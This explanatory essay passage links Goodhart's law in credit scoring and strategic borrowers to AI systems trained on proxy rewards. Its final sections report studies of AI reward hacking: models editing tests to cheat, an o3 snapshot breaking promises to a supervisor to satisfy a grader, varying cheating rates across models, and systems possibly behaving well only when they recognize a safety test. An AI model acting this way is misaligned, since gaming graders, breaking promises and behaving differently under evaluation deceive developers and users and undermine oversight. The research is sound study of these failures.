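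This works as a forecasting strategy, but every borrower bears a cost, and a planner who counted those costs would like the steeper slope much less. The result also relies on $\delta$ being fixed. With quadratic costs, a steeper slope would generally lead people to manipulate more, and by differing amounts.

In the draft's simulations with quadratic costs, there is almost no difference between the Nash model and the best committed one. This result probably doesn't tell us much about borrowers who differ in cost, because all the simulated borrowers have the same $c$. When $c$ is the same for everyone, stronger borrowers still report higher values than weaker ones, and refitting the model corrects for nearly all of the manipulation.

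An abstract on a Northern Finance Association conference programme appears to describe a later version of the paper. In that version, manipulation is no longer all-or-nothing, its costs are quadratic, and borrowers differ in how much they care about interest rates. The refitted slope rises unless those differences add enough noise. A lender that can commit should discourage manipulation in this version by posting a slightly lower slope and a slightly higher intercept. The intercept matters because borrowers with a higher predicted repayment probability gain less from raising that probability further. This is close to Frankel and Kartik's advice, and it suggests the case for encouraging manipulation is specific to the all-or-nothing setting.

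### A field experiment in Kenya

In all these models the theorist assumes the costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured them in Kenya for *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018, revised 2023). Some lenders there set credit limits based on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers had begun to learn what the lenders reward. One fraudster reportedly used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

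They built a smartphone app with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi and gave it to 1,557 people. The app recorded phone use and paid rewards based on it. Calls and texts made when no rewards depended on them served as unmanipulated training data for predicting characteristics such as income and intelligence.

To estimate manipulation costs, the researchers randomly assigned people to simple rules that paid for one behaviour, such as making more calls in a given week or receiving more texts. The more people changed a behaviour for a given reward, the easier it must be to manipulate. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. People found it harder to change the variability of their call lengths than the average. They also differed a great deal in their ability to manipulate. Those who described themselves as tech-savvy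 found it easier, but most of the variation had no visible explanation. Frankel and Kartik's model is about this kind of difference, which a lender cannot correct for person by person.

To keep the estimation manageable, the experimenters assumed that changing one behaviour does not make another easier to change, and that someone who is twice as good as average at manipulating one behaviour is twice as good at all of them.

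They then trained models with two methods. The standard one fitted the clean data. The "strategy-robust" one was essentially the general algorithm of Hennessy and Goodhart, who suggest it could also handle people who differ if a distribution of costs replaced the single known cost. Björkegren and colleagues likewise find that only the intercept needs to change if costs are the same for everyone. Most of the adjustment in their method usually comes from differences between people.

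In the test, the app offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it classified them as, say, high earners. The experimenters varied how much they told people about the rule. Disclosing it cut the predictive performance of the standard models by 17 percent on average, and that of the strategy-robust models by 6 percent. The experimenters estimate that moving from a secret rule to a public one, with the best model for each, would reduce performance by less than 8 percent.

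Their simulations also indicate how accurate the cost estimates need to be. In one deliberately severe case, the most predictive of three covariates is also the easiest to manipulate, and some people are ten times better at it than others:

| Model | Squared error on clean data | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Strategy-robust, costs known in training | 9.16 | 1.94 |
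| Strategy-robust, only the distribution of costs known | 7.00 | 3.38 |
| Strategy-robust, costs set at twice their true level and interactions ignored | 6.89 | 10.83 |

Even badly wrong cost estimates are far better than none. Refitting after each round doesn't solve the problem in this case, because the model swings between relying heavily on the manipulable covariate and nearly ignoring it, and still hasn't settled after a thousand rounds. In another simulation, Lasso wrongly drops the hard-to-manipulate covariate first, because the easily manipulated one predicts slightly better in clean data. This limits Hennessy and Goodhart's suggestion that tighter penalties are a rough remedy for the bias.

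The experiment is the best evidence so far that the approach works in practice, but it offered only small prizes for appearing rich or clever, and no one had to repay a loan. It also assumes that manipulation costs are stable over time, so a lender that measures them once is vulnerable if they later fall.

### When manipulation becomes cheap

Language models are one reason to expect that. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, how people should divide their effort to improve a score. In most settings, their advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response, although the models were not given the exact scoring formula. They sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth.

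If everyone has the same adviser, differences in gaming skill might shrink. That could help the statistician, since a uniform fall in the cost of gaming makes the bias larger but leaves it easy to subtract. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026), a study of AI-written loan applications, shows why the differences may not shrink. It uses 231,144 loan requests posted on Prosper, an American lending platform, between April 2007 and October 2008. Borrowers described themselves and their plans in their own words. Individual lenders funded 19,484 of the requests, and 35 percent of those loans defaulted.

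The researchers prompted ChatGPT to rewrite the old descriptions so that they were better written and more likely to get funding. Human readers rated the new versions as better written and were more willing to lend. The team then trained a model to imitate the original lenders, using the text and the financial data, and corrected for outcomes being known only for funded loans.

If lenders keep making decisions as before, the false positive rate, which measures how often bad borrowers get funded, more than doubles, rising by 8.31 percentage points. Lenders' return on investment falls from 23.9 to 14.5 percent. When the researchers retrain the lender model on applications that include rewritten ones, it relies more on hard information such as credit grades and debt ratios, and the return rises to 20.6 percent, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

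The missing third matters for Hennessy and Goodhart's model because it shows that equal costs are not enough for the intercept correction to work. Manipulation must also preserve the differences between people. In the study's equilibrium, every borrower rewrites because rewriting costs so little. Universal manipulation restored full accuracy in Gamba and Hennessy's all-or-nothing case because it added the same amount to every report, which left the differences between borrowers intact. ChatGPT instead makes the descriptions more alike, since it helps careless writers much more than careful ones. A lender who knows that everyone used it still can't work out what each borrower originally wrote.

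The figures come from a simulation, since no Prosper borrower in 2008 had ChatGPT, and the platform has since stopped using borrowers' descriptions altogether.

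## What does the analysis say about AI systems trained on proxies?

London Business School's list of Hennessy's publications includes nothing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. His profile page there, *Christopher Hennessy*, doesn't mention it either. Other researchers have connected his work to alignment, usually citing the 2023 paper briefly before setting up a different problem.

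In the lending case, a machine-learning model scores people, and the people adapt. In reinforcement learning, the AI system is the one that adapts. It tries out actions, a reward function scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can seldom write down everything they want, so the reward is a proxy. For language models, it often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgments. The developer wants an accurate score only as a means to good behaviour.

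Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, cite Hennessy and Goodhart for the case where a model evaluates an agent's actions, but study reinforcement learning. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states, where an agent's reward depends on where it goes. For each world they drew a true reward function and a second one at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some almost unrelated to it. They optimized each proxy harder and harder and tracked the true reward.

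True reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of their 30,400 data points. That share depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often real AI systems fail. But these failures occurred even though the agents were just solutions to an optimization problem, with no knowledge that anyone was scoring them.

### Which kind of Goodhart failure is it?

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

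- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors, so the best-scoring applicant is usually a little worse than the score suggests.
- **Extremal:** optimization reaches unusual cases, where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** whoever uses the measure breaks its link to the goal by intervening, like a teacher who raises the marks and leaves the learning as it was.
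- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals acts on the measure.

Hennessy and Goodhart's 2023 model is adversarial, and its closest match in that category is what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. The name comes from a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In this effect, an incentive leads people to raise the metric through a cause that was constant or unobserved when the regulator first studied the relationship. In the 2023 model, that cause is manipulation, which is absent from the clean data.

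The other mechanisms do not contribute to the bias. The true relationship is linear everywhere, so it does not fail at extreme values. The bias would appear even if the data contained no noise, and the statistician never changes the covariates herself.

AI training is harder to classify. In the environments Karwowski and colleagues study, the developer's software does the optimizing, so there is no second party with its own goals, and the trouble comes from optimizing an imperfect proxy too far. Training becomes adversarial in the lender's sense if the AI system models the process that scores it and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

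### A reward model in place of the lender's formula

The formulas in the 2023 paper also apply to a simple version of training AI systems on proxies. Hennessy and Goodhart don't apply them this way, and doing so here is only an illustration.

Suppose a reward model gives each answer the score $b_0+\sum_j b_jx_j$, where the $x_j$ are features such as length or politeness. In the AI system's answers before training, the features are independent and normally distributed, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from this starting behaviour. The penalty is $\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

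$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities of different answers before training and $\pi$ the probabilities after it. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it gets large when the system often gives answers that it used to give very rarely.

The best policy multiplies each old probability by $e^{\text{score}/\eta}$ and rescales. With normal features, this moves the mean of feature $j$ by some amount $a_j$ and leaves the variance alone, and the divergence comes to $\sum_j a_j^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Training therefore maximizes

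$$\sum_j b_ja_j-\frac{\eta}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j a_j^2 .$$

A loan applicant with quadratic costs solves the same problem, with $c=\eta/\sigma^2$. The shift in each feature is $a_j=\sigma^2b_j/\eta$, and the average score rises by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\eta}\sum_j b_j^2 ,$$

which is the Goodhart bias of the naive lender. With slopes of 0.6 and −0.3 and $\eta=\sigma^2=1$, the score goes up by 0.45 and the penalty is 0.225, the same numbers as before. Halving $\eta$ doubles the rise to 0.9.

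If the variances differ, each feature has its own cost, $c_j=\eta/\sigma_j^2$, and training mostly changes the features that already varied widely. For example, if a system's answers range from one line to ten pages, training will change their length long before it changes a habit the system rarely departs from.

If longer or politer answers are no better, the scores rise without any improvement in quality. A developer who knows $c$ can copy the lender's intercept correction and subtract 0.45 from every score, which makes the average score an accurate measure of quality again. But because the constant is the same for every answer, training on the corrected reward produces the same system as before. The correction is enough for the lender, who only wants to predict repayment, but the developer also needs the system to give good answers.

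The developer's position is more like that of Hennessy and Goodhart's planner, who objects to the manipulation itself and uses smaller slopes to reduce it. Smaller slopes or a higher $\eta$ would reduce manipulation here too, but both would also reduce any real improvement from training.

### Where the translation breaks

In the 2023 model, manipulation never changes the true outcome. But an AI system trained to write longer answers really does write longer answers, and users have to read them. If $\beta_j$ is the effect that feature $j$ actually has on quality, true quality changes by

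$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\eta}\sum_j \beta_jb_j .$$

If the reward model's slopes equal the true effects ($\beta_j=b_j$), the whole rise in the score reflects better quality, with no bias. The whole rise is bias when the features have no effect on quality, as in the lending model. Quality can also fall. If the true effects are 0.1 and 0.5 while the reward slopes are still 0.6 and −0.3, the score rises by 0.45 and quality falls by 0.09. Subtracting 0.45 from the score would then still overstate quality by 0.09.

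The developer also has no data as good as the lender's clean data. Human ratings of the system's early answers are little help in judging the quite different answers it will give after training. Hennessy and Goodhart's general algorithm would help the developer predict what those answers will look like, but someone would still have to judge how good they are.

The developer may not know the costs, even though it seems better placed than any lender because it sets $\eta$ and can estimate $\sigma^2$ by sampling answers before training. The cost formula depends on the features being normally distributed, which makes extreme scores extremely rare. Suppose instead that the reward model mistakenly gives 10,000 points to a strange answer that the untrained system produces once in a hundred million tries. A system that gives this answer 1 percent of the time raises its average score by 100 points,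 at a divergence of only about 0.13. In the normal case, with one feature, a slope of 1 and $\sigma=1$, the same divergence raises the average by half a point.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) cites an earlier proof that if rewards have heavy tails, meaning that very high scores are not rare enough, there is always some policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward. Training may not find such a policy, but the penalty doesn't rule it out.

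### When does true quality fall?

In the linear illustration, quality either keeps rising as training pressure increases or falls from the start. Language models have behaved differently. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained reward models to imitate a "gold standard" reward, then optimized a language model against the imitations. According to Karwowski and colleagues, performance on the gold standard rose and then fell, and this pattern was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data. The gold standard was also a stand-in for human judgment, so the experiment measured how far a learned score departs from its source, but only indirectly what people would have thought of the answers.

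Quality can rise and then fall during training if it is a curved function of length while the reward model is linear. Suppose the reward has a slope of 1 on length, and true quality is $x-x^2/4$. As training moves average length up from zero, quality improves until the shift reaches 2, then declines. By a shift of 4, quality is back where it started, while the reward score has risen by 4. This is an extremal failure, and it might easily go undetected in data from the original answers, because the curve is nearly straight near zero.

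Karwowski and colleagues found that optimizing a proxy can also end up lowering the true reward even without curvature. In their setting, both rewards are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. These frequencies have limits (for example, an agent can't spend more than 100% of its time in one state), and the possible combinations form a many-sided solid. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, optimizing the proxy nearly always improves both at first. Then the agent reaches a face of the solid and has to turn along it, and the new direction may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They use this geometry to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the drop in true reward.

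Majka and El-Mhamdi ask where optimization ends up if it never stops. They write the proxy as $M=G+\xi$, the goal plus a discrepancy, and represent optimization by keeping only cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$ and raising $m$ indefinitely. They distinguish four results:

| Goodhart effect | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal reaches its maximum |
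| Benign | The correlation fades, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

If $G$ and $\xi$ are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the effect is benign. The expected goal grows roughly as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\,m .$$

If the goal has a variance of 4, the discrepancy has a variance of 1, and the two have no covariance, raising the threshold by one point raises the goal by 0.8 points. The condition on the variances guards against discrepancies that are large where the goal is low. For example, if the variances are instead 1 and 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the formula shows the goal falling by 0.25 points for each point added to the threshold.

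In their example of the strong effect, the discrepancy between proxy and goal is heavy-tailed and is largest where the goal is lowest. Selecting for a high proxy then selects almost entirely for error, and the expected value of the goal tends to zero. It does so faster when the tail is lighter, whereas earlier work that assumed independence found heavier tails to be worse. This is one constructed example and doesn't establish a general rule about tails. It does suggest that a developer should look at which answers a reward model gets wrong as well as how many. Slightly overrating mediocre answers does limited damage, but if a terrible answer gets a huge score, optimization will find it.

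### Do AI systems pursue the grader?

The analysis applies even if an AI system doesn't know that it has a reward model. Loan applicants, by contrast, know about the formula and change their behaviour when it changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems do the same. It calls a system reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the system's output. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the system answers 4.

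Prompts like this are an unreliable test because a capable system may recognize the set-up and choose the answer that looks good. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the system's beliefs by training two copies of it further, each on a different set of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One set describes a grader that rewards, for example, double quotation marks in code, and users who prefer single ones. The other set reverses these preferences. If both copies tend to write what their own grader supposedly rewards, the system is favoring the grader's preferences over the users'.

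The conflict between grader and users is essential. In early trials with documents about only one party, systems treated everyone else as wanting the same thing, so following the grader looked the same as serving the user.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four snapshots from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional European law, the model's tendencies changed much less.

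The team then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the system has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and it can finish the work only by using it. The rates of broken promises were:

| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

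Before reading any documents, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often as in the 87 percent case. Learning that the grader valued honesty made it honest. Like Lucas's forecasters, a developer who saw only the 9 percent figure would have a good record under one policy but little evidence about the next.

The experiment resembles the one in Kenya, where researchers also varied what they rewarded and measured the response. But here the response can do harm, because a broken promise is itself a bad outcome, not just a misleading report.

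Højmark and colleagues checked their method on systems that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so these systems seem to have learned something broader than a single way of cheating.

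The evidence that reward-seeking rose during training comes from one run of one system, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The researchers also had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, so a failure to find reward-seeking in another system would be hard to interpret. Still, the late snapshot behaved much as Hennessy and Goodhart assume loan applicants do, which makes the adversarial reading of AI training more plausible than the mathematics alone would.

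Finished systems differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which averages over 25 scenarios, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the tracker's figure for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8 percent. Evidently, training on proxies doesn't have to produce a system that cheats often. But a low rate is weaker evidence about motives, because a reward-seeking system that recognized a safety test would have good reason to behave well in it.
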